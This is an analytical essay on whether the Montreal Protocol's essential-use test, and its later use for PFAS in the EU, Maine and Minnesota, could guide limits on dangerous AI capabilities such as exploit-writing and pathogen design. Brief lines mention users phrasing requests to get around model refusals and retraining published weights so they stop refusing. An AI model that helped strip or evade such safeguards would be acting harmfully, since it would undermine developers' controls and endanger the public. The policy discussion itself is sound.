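# Essential-use criteria as a basis for restricting dangerous AI capabilities

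## The essential-use test and the AI capabilities in question

An essential-use test is a rule for making exceptions to a ban. A government, or a group of governments under a treaty, bans a harmful substance but allows a particular use if society needs that use and nothing safer can do the job. The test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, and European regulators have since taken it up for other chemicals. Whether it could also guide limits on artificial intelligence is a newer question. Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in software, or help design dangerous organisms. Those abilities are also useful to people who repair software and develop vaccines, so a flat ban would hinder their work, and a ban with exceptions needs a principle for choosing them.

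### The text of the test

The countries that belong to the Montreal Protocol adopted the test at their fourth meeting, in 1992. Under the United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, a use of a controlled substance qualifies as essential only if it meets two criteria.

Under the treaty's necessity criterion, a use must be "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life. Under the alternatives criterion, there must also be "no available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for health and the environment. The requirement that substitutes be acceptable guards against what chemists call regrettable substitution, the replacement of a harmful substance with one that turns out as bad or worse. A use must meet both criteria, so a scented living-room spray fails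 as unnecessary even if no other propellant works as well, and a necessary hospital use still fails if another gas is a suitable substitute.

A use that meets both criteria is essential, but the decision allows new production and consumption for that use only under two further conditions. Users must have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks of the substance, banked or recycled, must be insufficient in quantity or quality.

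A country nominates a use for an exemption, which would permit it to produce or consume a stated amount for that use over a stated period. A standing panel of technical and economic experts then advises on the amount, the duration, the emission controls and the steps needed to make alternatives available. The panel's later reports must also consider which uses no longer qualify, so the drafters clearly expected uses to lose their essential status.

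Neither criterion requires an estimate of how much damage the particular use does. The parties had already settled the question of harm when they decided to control the substance. Anyone applying the test to AI would likewise have to decide first which capabilities to control, and the test provides no way to choose them.

### Ozone, PFAS and the trouble with doses

Ozone-depleting substances are industrial chemicals that rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone there, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as refrigerants and aerosol propellants. Scientists realised in the mid-1970s that CFCs could thin the ozone layer, as Parker and Young recount in a post on the Montreal Protocol's benefits for the climate. In 1985, scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Public health experts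 immediately warned about the extra ultraviolet light, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of some 15,000 chemicals, according to *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. They are used in stain-resistant clothing, cookware and food packaging. They are nicknamed "forever chemicals" because they barely break down in nature, and they travel long distances in water. *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, a study of warning labels, notes links to cancer and developmental problems.

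Regulators usually control a poison by its dose. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a newsletter essay on the history of American risk regulation, traces the standard procedure to a 1983 report by the National Research Council. Officials identify the hazard, work out how harm rises with dose, estimate how much people take in, and use these findings to describe the risk. Experts disagree most about the dose-response step. Some assume that exposure below a threshold is harmless, while others assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose and that no dose above zero is completely safe. The choice can change the risk estimate by orders of magnitude.

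Persistence makes this worse because the dose keeps growing. If industry emits a fixed amount E each year and the substance breaks down in the environment at a yearly rate k, the stock climbs towards E/k. That is about a week's emissions for a substance that lasts a week on average, and a hundred years' emissions for one that lasts a hundred years, as one of the most common CFCs roughly does. If somebody discovers a new harm from the longer-lived substance in year forty, most of the stock will remain for decades even if all emissions stop that day. A cap on yearly emissions lowers the level at which the stock settles, but it does not make a mistake reversible. Under those conditions, it makes sense to ask whether each use is worth having at all. *Is a Seismic Shift in the Landscape of PFAS Uses Occurring?* singles out open, dispersive uses as the worst possible pattern for extremely persistent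 chemicals.

In *The PFAS roadmap*, Cousins and Figuière say that an immediate ban on every use of PFAS would be impractical. They see the essential-use idea as a way to sort those uses, so that regulators could eliminate non-essential ones without the long search for an equally effective substitute that normally precedes a ban. *Identifying non-essential uses to phase out substances of very high concern* reports that the European Commission took up the idea in 2020, when it announced that it would give priority to phasing out the most harmful chemicals unless their use is essential for society. Officials and industry have argued since then about what "essential" and "necessary" mean, and five European countries have proposed restricting PFAS as a family.

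### Hazardous capabilities and where a limit can act

A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or the model escapes control. The word "hazard" comes from safety engineering, where it means a potential source of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies it to the capability itself, reasoning that whether a capability leads to harm depends on who has it.

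A model that finds flaws in programs and writes code to exploit them, for example, can help a company's engineers fix the flaws or help an intruder get in, and both uses begin with much the same work. A model that is good at biological design can speed up medical research or help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Chin points out that a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, whereas a biological weapon still has to be produced and released, which leaves more places to stop it.

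The field has no agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of "dual-use" for AI, so it relied on a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The order covered models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. One proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is for an expert regulator to keep a list of only those capabilities whose harms would be too serious to remedy afterwards, and to revise it as circumstances change. Such a list would closely resemble the schedule of controlled substances that the Montreal Protocol depends on. The same paper warns that a regulator might expand the list over time until it overburdens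 developers.

A limit can apply at four stages: training, release, access and use. At the first stage, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is an imprecise way to restrict dangerous capabilities, because it restricts everything a larger model might do, harmful or not. A developer can also try to remove one capability from a model and leave the rest. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such "unlearning" can make models safer, but it also prevents some beneficial uses of the removed capability.

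After training, the developer decides whether to release the model and in what form, then who gets access, then what those people may do with it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) list available restrictions that include controlling who can use a model and for what purpose, filtering its outputs, and tracing outputs back to users. They acknowledge that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, so they recommend restricting a capability only when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it. These conditions do not include whether users need the capability, but an exemption for essential uses would address their concern about losing legitimate uses.

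How much control a developer keeps after releasing a model depends on where the model runs. A model consists mainly of its weights, hundreds of billions or more numbers that are set during training and determine its behaviour. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users send requests over the internet, and the developer can check who they are, refuse requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also give one hospital or one security team a capability that it withholds from everybody else. These controls are imperfect, because users find phrasings that get around refusals and thieves may steal the weights, but the developer can keep improving the controls.

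If the developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model and OpenAI with gpt-oss-120B, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. They can also train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests. Releasing the weights is practically irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, and this is where the comparison with persistent chemicals is closest. The comparison is inexact because a CFC molecule destroys ozone whatever anyone intends, while a copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it. But an exemption for a named use is still meaningless for published weights, because nobody can restrict the capability to that use.

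### Chemicals as a model for AI so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a worked-out essential-use rule for AI capabilities. There are scattered comparisons between AI and dangerous substances, but most draw on other parts of chemicals law.

The proposal closest in reasoning to the essential-use test is Stark's (2019) *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, though it does not mention the Montreal Protocol. Stark argues that facial recognition is so harmful by design, above all in how it sorts people by race, that governments should ban it for almost all practical purposes. He asks why anyone would introduce so invasive a technology to confirm identity online "when other mechanisms will do as well", which is in effect the alternatives criterion. He also argues that playful phone-camera filters do not justify the harm, which resembles the necessity criterion. He sees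 one possible limited use, as an aid for people with impaired vision, and suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration might oversee it. This combination of a ban, a test of uses and a supervised exception is easier to apply to facial recognition, a distinct product that a company can decline to build, than to an ability inside a general model that also writes letters and debugs code.

Leigh Dodds (2020) draws on chemicals law in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post he calls a thought experiment. He starts from REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, and its principle of "no data, no market", which requires a company that wants to sell a substance to supply evidence about its risks. He suggests that makers of certain AI systems, such as driverless cars, might register them, test them by agreed protocols, and share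 data and costs with one another. He allows that society may want to ban some applications outright. But his scheme does not check whether a use is needed, so a frivolous system would pass if it were well documented.

Writers on AI treaties cite the Montreal Protocol more often, usually as proof that countries can agree to give up a technology. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI outside a single international laboratory, and point to the phase-out of CFCs in favour of safer HFCs. (HFCs spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.) *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. In a talk on the draft treaty, *What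 Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the CFC ban as a precedent only in the sense that countries have done something similar before. The draft preserves access to current AI applications because its drafters consider them safe, regardless of whether anyone needs them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements end and discusses the Montreal Protocol for its withdrawal clause, which no country has used. His proposals for loosening an AI agreement mostly concern conditions for raising the permitted scale of training for all signatories at once. An essential-use exemption would instead keep the ban in place and permit individual uses. A treaty could include both. If it allowed only the general relaxation, a hospital with an urgent need would have to wait until the conditions for relaxing the limit for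 every signatory were met.

PFAS appear in this literature mainly as a warning. Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a podcast episode with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades, uses their history to urge caution before AI becomes too entangled in society to undo. The newsletter essay on forever chemicals draws lessons about measurement and acknowledges where the comparison fails. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small change to one can alter how safe it is. Limits on a machine that produces information also raise questions of free expression that limits on refrigerants do not. Both objections also apply to an essential-use rule. The first makes it hard to say exactly what the regulator has banned, and the second means that a regulator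 judging need would sometimes be judging what people may ask and read.

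## What counts as necessary

Whether something is necessary depends on who needs it, for what purpose, and what else they could use, so anyone who applies the necessity criterion has to settle all three. A surgeon, for example, needs a gown that repels blood to operate without spreading infection, but only because plain cotton lets blood through. Delegates at the 1992 meeting that adopted the Montreal test already recognized this. One example they discussed was air conditioning, which might be essential in one setting and a luxury in another.

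Almost anything can sound necessary if the speaker leaves out the purpose. A ski racer needs fluorinated wax to win, and a cook needs a non-stick pan to fry an egg without fat. In the 1980s, the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished a stricter sense of "need", in which a person needs something only if they will be harmed without it. The necessity criterion is closest to that sense, applied to a whole society. This does not settle how much harm is enough, or how far people should have to adapt before they count as harmed.

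### Product, function and substance

A request to keep using a banned substance usually combines three questions: whether people need the end product, whether the product has to do the particular thing the substance makes it do, and whether the substance is the only acceptable way to make it do that. The use is essential only if the answer to all three is yes.

*Finding essentiality feasible* (Cousins, De Witt and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for deciding whether a use of PFAS is essential. An evaluator identifies what the chemical does in a product, decides whether health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it, and only then looks for alternatives. The evaluator considers three levels of function. In a frying pan, the chemical function of the fluorinated coating is to repel oil and water, and its end-use function is to stop food from sticking. The service function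 is the pan's wider purpose, presumably to cook a meal. A use counts as essential only if people need the chemical at every level. The pan's coating is not essential because people can cook in cast iron instead.

Cosmetics fail for a different reason. Cousins and colleagues accept that some people consider them important for well-being and self-esteem, but the PFAS in a cream only help it to spread or to repel liquid, and contribute nothing to that benefit. A mobile phone is more complicated because it contains PFAS in its battery, circuit boards, semiconductors, wiring and fingerprint-resistant screen coating. An evaluator would have to assess each component separately, so the phone's importance to modern life does not make the PFAS in the coating essential.

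A general-purpose AI model has many uses, so whether society needs the model is too broad a question to guide a restriction on one of its capabilities. Suppose a hospital wants a model that can write working exploits for software flaws, so that it can test its own systems. Society needs the hospital, and the hospital needs to find its flaws before an intruder does. Whether the hospital needs a model that writes exploits, rather than one that only points to the faulty lines of code, is a separate, largely technical question.

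### Three categories of use

*The concept of essential use* (Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues, 2019), published two years before that procedure, sorts uses into three categories. A use is non-essential if health, safety and the functioning of society do not depend on it and the main reason for it is a market opportunity. The paper's examples are dental floss, water-repellent surfer shorts and ski wax. A substitutable use does an important job that something else can now do well enough, as with certain water-resistant textiles and most uses of one common type of firefighting foam. An essential use does an important job for which nobody has yet established an alternative, as with certain medical devices and protective clothing for some workers. Even these uses are essential only for the time being, and the paper calls for constant pressure to find replacements.

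The essential-use approach is radical in letting a regulator ban a non-essential use even when no alternative exists. Under REACH, a company can apply to keep using a listed substance by showing that the social and economic benefits, including jobs and trade, outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. A maker of ski wax could try to argue on those grounds, but not under the three categories, because skiing faster is not a matter of health or safety.

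Some cases look easy to judge. After a Swedish campaign group publicised the PFAS in cosmetics, L'Oréal, H&M and several other brands quickly announced that they would stop using them, so substitutes were evidently available. Skiers had working hydrocarbon waxes before fluorinated ones were introduced.

The everyday waterproof jacket is harder to classify. Cousins and colleagues place it in a grey zone between non-essential and substitutable, because some people think a stain-proof, waterproof jacket is necessary and others think it is just nice to have. The classification also depends a good deal on how the regulator defines the jacket's function. If the jacket only has to keep rain off, there is a substitute, because fluorine-free treatments repelled water as well as the newer fluorinated ones did. If it also has to repel cooking oil, there was no substitute in 2019, because only fluorinated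 coatings had proved effective against oils. Oil resistance matters for a surgical gown, which may have to resist gastric fluid, but it hardly matters for a jacket worn on a walk in the rain.

An applicant who can define the function a substance must serve can make almost any substance irreplaceable. For example, the US military's specification for firefighting foam set a performance standard but also required fluorinated chemistry, so a fluorine-free foam could not qualify however well it put out fires. Meanwhile, commercial airports outside the US had switched to fluorine-free foams and were using them to extinguish fuel fires. Congress has since lifted the requirement.

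The same thing could easily happen with AI. A security company might tell a regulator that it needs a model able to break into networks unaided, or that it needs its clients' software repaired. Both could be true, but the second leaves much more room for a safer tool.

### The European Commission's criteria

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) is probably the fullest official attempt to define an essential use. It covers what the Commission calls the most harmful substances, including carcinogens, hormone disruptors and chemicals that are very persistent and build up in living things. Its two criteria are close to the Montreal Protocol's, but the Commission adds two lists, one for "necessary for health or safety" and one for "critical for the functioning of society".

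The health and safety list runs from treating illness and securing clean water to seatbelts, fire alarms and the police. For the functioning of society, the Commission gives six purposes and says that there may be others:

- services that must keep running, such as energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure
- defence and security
- preventing or repairing damage from natural disasters
- protecting and restoring the environment
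- scientific research and development
- protecting cultural heritage.

A service belongs on the list if its failure would significantly disrupt public safety and security or have "other dramatic consequences". The Commission wants regulators to judge this by the effect on society rather than on an individual. The use must also be directly linked to the purpose. Functions that offer only convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury should normally not qualify.

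Whether a substance is necessary depends on how it is used. It might be necessary in a surgical lamp but not in a shop lamp, or in an aircraft engine but not in the decoration of an aircraft seat. The European Commission says it does not intend to determine whether a product or service is itself essential. That is hard to accept, because a regulator who allows the substance in the surgical lamp and refuses it in the shop lamp has decided that surgery matters more than shopping. The decision is sensible, but regulators should admit that they are judging what people need light for.

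The lists are narrower than the Montreal wording on culture. The Montreal wording includes society's cultural and intellectual life without further limits, while the Commission includes only the conservation of cultural heritage. A chemical for restoring a historic monument might therefore qualify, but one for making a new sculpture probably would not.

If regulators applied these lists to AI, they would count as necessary some uses that regulators may want to restrict. The lists include cybersecurity among the services that prevent danger to the public. They also include research done under controlled conditions in a laboratory or university, which is where most people with a legitimate reason to want a model's help with dangerous pathogens work. The lists would exclude people whose interest is only curiosity or commercial gain, but they would be little help in deciding which of two virologists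 should have access.

The Commission accepts an alternative that performs worse than the banned substance, provided society finds the result acceptable and the alternative is safer over its whole life cycle. Somebody must therefore decide how much performance people can do without, which is also a judgement about need. The Commission acknowledges that the two criteria can depend on each other. Individual laws may add tests of technical and economic feasibility. The Commission also recommends describing each use narrowly enough that applicants can show there are no alternatives. A determined applicant could exploit that advice in the same way as in the jacket and foam examples.

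A regulator can apply either criterion first and stop as soon as a use clearly fails one. A regulator who wants to avoid arguing about values can start with the alternatives criterion and, for many consumer products, never have to apply the necessity criterion.

The essential-use concept "only has legal effect when introduced into specific legislation", and no EU law defined an essential use when the Commission published its criteria in April 2024. The Commission left it to future laws to set the procedure and name the decision-makers.

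### Luxury and subsistence

*Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, a 1993 essay on greenhouse gases by the philosopher Henry Shue, makes the ethical case for giving up conveniences before necessities. A common economic approach was to cut emissions wherever cutting was cheapest. Shue objected that this treats gas from a poor farmer's rice field as interchangeable with gas from a rich commuter's car. The cheapest cut might fall on the farmer, who cannot eat without those emissions. Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so others can keep luxuries, even if the total cost is lower.

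The essential-use test has the same order of priority, but it only loosely matches Shue's distinction. Shue was concerned with whether particular people could live decently. The Montreal and Commission criteria refer to "society", and a use can be critical to a rich society's functioning (making semiconductors, say) without anyone needing it for subsistence. Shue's distinction also allows luxuries once everybody's basic needs are met, if the atmosphere can still absorb the gas, whereas the essential-use test does not. This stricter rule is easier to defend for a chemical that accumulates for centuries, since there may be no safe amount left to share.

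The limited quantity is less obvious with AI, because one person's use of a model to find software flaws does not leave less of the capability for others. The chance that at least one user causes a disaster does grow with the number of users. If each user independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that at least one of N users does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a thousand users give a risk of about 0.1 percent, and a million users give about 63 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and real users are neither equally dangerous nor independent. But if access has to shrink to keep the risk down, Shue's reasoning supports removing access from casual users before hospitals.

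### Subjectivity, paternalism and exposure

Critics in the chemical industry say that essentiality is too subjective a basis for regulation. One noted that countries drew up different lists of essential activities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics also argued that if society had judged PFAS in protective equipment non-essential before 2020, it would have been defenceless when the virus arrived. This hypothetical is poorly chosen, because the 2019 paper gave protective clothing for workers as an example of an essential use.

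Cousins and colleagues largely concede the general point and expect regions to disagree, as they already do about chemicals. The EU handles a similar disagreement over pesticides by dividing its territory into northern, central and southern zones, and countries recognise one another's product approvals only within their zone. Chemicals laws also often have emergency clauses for sudden needs. Allowing for regional differences is reasonable for pesticides, which are used in a particular field and climate. It is less reassuring for an AI model, because once one country allows its developers to publish the model, people everywhere can download it.

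The charge of paternalism is that officials would take away things people enjoy because the officials do not think they need them. Cousins and colleagues mostly reply that the prospect of a phase-out pushes companies to invent safer products, and that consumers want those products. Both may be true, but neither helps someone who preferred the old products. A better reply is that paternalism means restricting people for their own good, while this restriction protects others, because PFAS from one household's frying pan can end up in another household's drinking water. This still leaves the objection that a ban on convenience uses takes no account of how much anyone values them, and the Commission expressly sets aside whether an individual consumer finds a use essential.

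The test can also seem to leave out exposure. A sealed bearing inside a chair and a spray that people breathe in may contain the same chemical, and neither criterion distinguishes between them. This is partly deliberate, because Cousins and colleagues want to avoid assessing thousands of PFAS one at a time. They therefore treat a worrying property such as persistence as reason enough to begin a phase-out. They also count releases over a product's whole life, including manufacture and disposal. Regulators still consider exposure, however. The Commission would normally attach conditions to an essential use to minimise emissions. Minnesota officials advised the legislature to exempt internal components in 11 product categories until 2032, partly because such parts pose less threat of direct human exposure, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

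An AI regulator has good reason to consider exposure, because a model's risk depends heavily on whether it runs under supervision or on anyone's laptop.

The last objection is that nobody has said who decides. Cousins and colleagues think a regulator, a manufacturer or a public purchasing officer could all apply the concept, and that social scientists might survey the public about what counts as critical. That flexibility suits a retailer revising its product range, but not a government that wants its bans to survive in court.

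An essential-use test is hard to fit into EU chemicals law, which since about 2000 has mostly regulated by measured risk, using thresholds and cost-benefit analysis. A finding that society can do without a coating on a pan is not quantitative. REACH is also a single-market law, and its text does not establish societal need as a general test. If the Commission introduced one through an administrative measure, manufacturers could argue that it exceeded the Commission's powers, infringed their property rights and was disproportionate. A legislative amendment would be safer.

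EU decisions have also used the word "essential" with very little justification. For example, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision that let some countries keep using the pesticide aldicarb for a short list of "essential uses". The judges relied on the limits of the list, the deadlines and the monitoring. They did not examine whether society needed the crops that aldicarb protected, or apply anything like the two Montreal criteria.

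### "Currently unavoidable" uses in Maine and Minnesota

Maine and Minnesota are among the American states that have written the test into law. Both will ban the sale of almost all products with intentionally added PFAS from January 2032, except where the state finds a "currently unavoidable use". Bergeson & Campbell report that Minnesota's statute defines this as a use that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no reasonably available alternative. Maine's definition is nearly the same.

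Maine's legislators went further and defined "essential" by two conditions. The product must need the PFAS to perform as intended, so that it would be unavailable without them. Its absence must also significantly increase bad health outcomes, leave people unable to reduce significant risks to health or the environment, or significantly disrupt the daily functions on which society relies. This definition is close to Wiggins's strict sense of need, and it makes the need for the end product an explicit part of the test.

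Maine is phasing in its ban, which has covered carpets, rugs and fabric treatments since January 2023 and goods such as cookware, cosmetics, cleaning products and upholstered furniture since January 2026. Companies requested 11 exemptions from the 2026 ban. In *Chapter 90*, a memo from the state's environmental department to the board that decides on the requests, Graham, Farris and Zgec (2025) recommended granting two.

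| Product | What the PFAS does | Alternatives described in the request | Staff advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookware and bakeware (3 requests) | Non-stick, heat-resistant coating | Well known and readily available | Refuse |
| Small kitchen appliances | Non-stick coating | Ceramic wears out sooner | Refuse |
| Coffee maker | Withstands heat and pressure in tubing, valves and pumps | Silicone and others; tubing may turn brittle and leak | Refuse |
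| Valve for concentrated cleaner | Controls dilution and resists corrosion | None adequate | Approve |
| Vented cap liners | Let gas escape so that containers do not fail | Several assessed, none suitable | Approve |
| Electric fragrance warmer | Insulates live parts and resists fire | Silicone usually falls short | Refuse |
| Plug-in air freshener | Insulates wiring and resists fire | Silicone usually falls short | Refuse |
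| Seal in a hand-lotion container | Withstands the lotion's ingredients | Others crack, swell or degrade | Refuse |
| Massage chair | Reduces friction and noise in bearings | Suppliers have not identified those that failed tests | Refuse |

Many of the applicants stretched the idea of health. Cookware makers argued that non-stick pans let people cook with less fat and wash up with less detergent. Coffee-machine applicants argued in part that making coffee at home can cost less than buying it elsewhere. Graham and colleagues dismissed these claims in a few lines, which is some evidence against the complaint that the criterion is too vague to use. Officials may still struggle with harder cases, such as the everyday jacket.

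The makers of the two air-freshener products said that PFAS insulation prevents electric shocks and fires. Air fresheners do need safe wiring, but that doesn't make air fresheners necessary to society. Staff found no evidence that losing them would cause any of the harms in the statute.

The approvals do not follow that reasoning as closely. Staff recommended the valve because the container depends on it and consumers might be hurt if it failed. They recommended the cap liners because the vents help several kinds of product function safely. They did not explain in either case what harm would follow if the product were no longer sold, though that is the last step in the statutory test. People could perhaps buy a weaker cleaner in an ordinary bottle. The cap liners are also used for haircare products, which look no more essential than hand lotion, yet the lotion's seal did not qualify. One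 difference is that the makers of the two approved products reported no suitable alternative. The lotion's maker said much the same about existing materials, however, but added that more time might produce one.

In eight of the nine refusals, staff cited both lack of need and the availability of alternatives. Only the hand-lotion seal was refused for lack of need alone. So the necessity criterion decided fewer cases on its own than the low approval rate suggests, and the finding on alternatives sometimes had little support. Staff based their recommendations on what the companies had submitted. For the air fresheners, they concluded that reasonable alternatives were available, although the applicants had said that silicone usually fell short. They used almost identical wording each time and did not describe any tests of their own.

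Pierce Atwood's *Maine PFAS Tracker* (2026) lists two uses that the board approved in October 2025, both for cleaning-product containers, and no others as of August 2026. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had supported both and urged the board to grant others. A company whose application is refused can apply again if it has new evidence.

Two out of 11 is not a good forecast for 2032, because the 2026 ban covers many of the products that Cousins and colleagues had called non-essential, such as dental floss and ski wax. The legislature had already decided most of the politically difficult cases itself, leaving officials to rule on products like air fresheners. The Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *PFAS in Products* lists exemptions for medical devices, semiconductors, motor vehicles, watercraft and firefighting foam, among others, so nobody has to show that a particular boat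 is necessary. Firefighting foam is exempt even though Cousins and colleagues considered most of its uses substitutable. Maine will also allow outdoor clothing for severe wet conditions, such as the waterproof jacket, after 2029 if it carries a label disclosing the PFAS, at least until the general ban in 2032.

Officials will soon face harder requests. Maine accepts proposals between 60 and 18 months before a ban takes effect, so it will accept them for the 2032 ban from January 2027 to mid-2030.

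Minnesota has no rulings to compare. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *PFAS in products currently unavoidable use* describes a rule still in preparation, with no adoption date. When the agency invited comments on how to define "essential", several manufacturers argued that their own products qualified. Public health and environmental groups generally thought a definition was unnecessary, the agency reported, and preferred to leave the decision to its commissioner. If there had to be a definition, they wanted a narrow one that would not exempt whole sectors. The agency presented draft concepts in February 2026 and expects to issue draft rules in 2027, according to the law firm Fredrikson. That leaves less than five years to adopt the rules and decide requests before the ban begins.

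## Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

Maine officials have advised on 11 requests under their state's test, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol (its member countries) ruled on requests almost every year for two decades. They kept ruling on requests for one pesticide, under a looser test, until 2024. Some exemptions fell from thousands of tonnes to zero, but others continued for well over a decade after the chemical's official end date. The largest remaining uses of ozone-depleting chemicals never had to pass a test of need.

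### From application to permission

The treaty's standing expert panel is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP. TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) describes an eight-step process that begins with a company's application to its own government. Only governments can nominate a use, so a company that cannot persuade its government gets no further. TEAP therefore saw only requests that a government already supported, and a high approval rate would not prove that the test was lenient.

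The government sends the nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 31 January of the year in which it wants an answer, and names experts who can take questions. The secretariat forwards it to TEAP, which assigns it to one of its technical committees (six in 2005, including one for medical products and one for halons). The committee checks the request against the criteria, and TEAP reviews the committee's work. By 30 April, TEAP either recommends the nomination or reports that it cannot. A working group open to every party then discusses the advice. The parties decide at their annual meeting and may attach conditions. If they approve the nomination, the government authorises the applicant, who still has to find a manufacturer willing to make the chemical.

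An exemption covered a stated quantity of a named substance for a stated period. A country could receive an exemption for several years, but the parties kept the right to review it, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) wanted updated figures every year. The country also had to report annually what it had made and imported under the exemption.

The treaty doesn't require permission to use old stock. It limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a factory that uses CFCs it has stored for ten years does not add to consumption. TEAP expected countries to use up stocks from before the phase-out before nominating any uses for exemption. In 2004 the parties also asked countries requesting CFCs to aim for no more than one year's operating supply. In an emergency between meetings, the secretariat could approve up to 20 tonnes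 after consulting TEAP.

At first only industrialised countries used the procedure, because developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing CFCs. The parties extended the procedure to developing countries through Decision XX/3, which TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) incorporates.

### Halons and a stock that is running down

Halons are gases that put out fires without leaving residue or damaging electronics. They contain bromine, which makes them destroy more ozone per kilogram than the common CFCs. Industrialised countries stopped producing them at the start of 1994, two years before CFCs, so halons were the first substances to go through the essential-use procedure.

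Governments nominated halon uses for exemption in 1994, but in Decision V/14 the parties allowed no production. They found that most uses had feasible alternatives and that banked and recycled halon would cover the rest. They came to the same conclusion for 1995. The condition about existing stocks was enough to refuse the requests, so the parties did not have to argue that uses such as putting out aircraft engine fires were unnecessary.

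The decision to rely on recycled halon rather than exempt new production was a good one at the time. It kept new halon out of the atmosphere and gave owners of old systems a reason to recover the gas. But it also let airlines buy recycled halon for thirty years without applying for permission, so no committee had to review progress toward a replacement each year.

The search for substitutes for halon 1301 has gone badly. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), on a meeting of the treaty's working group, TEAP's fire-suppression committee expects stocks of halon 1301 to run out in 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least 50 years. Aircraft engines and cargo compartments still have no accepted substitute, and the committee knew of no new extinguishing agent under active development.

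European and American regulators have approved a partial substitute, 2-BTP, which counts as a PFAS under the broader definitions. The aviation industry has indicated that it will not commit to 2-BTP without certainty that it will remain viable for the next 12 to 25 years. A possible PFAS restriction is therefore prolonging dependence on the chemicals 2-BTP could replace. The EU told the July meeting that its PFAS proposal could include exemptions for critical sectors without alternatives, but this may not reassure manufacturers designing aircraft for the 2060s.

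The committee suggested that the parties might want to change the nomination process, since other users of halon 1301 may come forward. India wanted a simpler process that developing countries could use. Australia urged owners not to destroy reclaimable halon, and the United States worried that some were destroying it for short-term gain. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) recounts that the parties had encouraged governments to reconsider trade restrictions that keep recycled halon from reaching those who need it. The July meeting ended discussion of the subject until 2027 at the earliest. If the committee's dates are right, airlines will probably need an exemption for new halon in the 2030s, about forty years after the parties refused the first requests for one.

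### CFCs in asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a pressurised can that sprays a measured amount of medicine into the lungs. For decades the propellant was a mixture of CFCs. Nobody seriously disputed that treating asthma was necessary, so the argument was almost entirely about alternatives to CFCs.

In the late 1990s, exemptions allowed industrialised countries on the order of 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for inhalers. By 2014 Russia's exemption was 212 tonnes. The last exemption was for China, which was allowed about 180 tonnes for 2015.

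Substitutes for CFC inhalers included inhalers with HFC propellants, first sold in the mid-1990s, and dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant. But each drug had to be reformulated, tested in trials and approved by regulators separately, and companies with profitable CFC inhalers had little reason to hurry. The parties responded by narrowing their definition of an inhaler.

Under Decision XII/2, a CFC inhaler approved after the end of 2000 counted as essential only if the product itself met both of the treaty's criteria. The parties defined a product by its brand or company, its active ingredients and its strength. A manufacturer could no longer justify a new CFC inhaler by citing the general importance of asthma treatment.

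Decision XV/5, adopted in 2003, dealt with salbutamol, the most common drug for relieving an asthma attack. Once the parties' seventeenth meeting began in December 2005, an industrialised country could get no more CFCs for essential uses unless it had submitted a plan for phasing out domestic use of CFC salbutamol inhalers. The plan had to name a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers. Every nomination also had to state the active ingredient, the intended market and the quantity, so that the committee could compare the request with the substitutes sold for that drug in that market.

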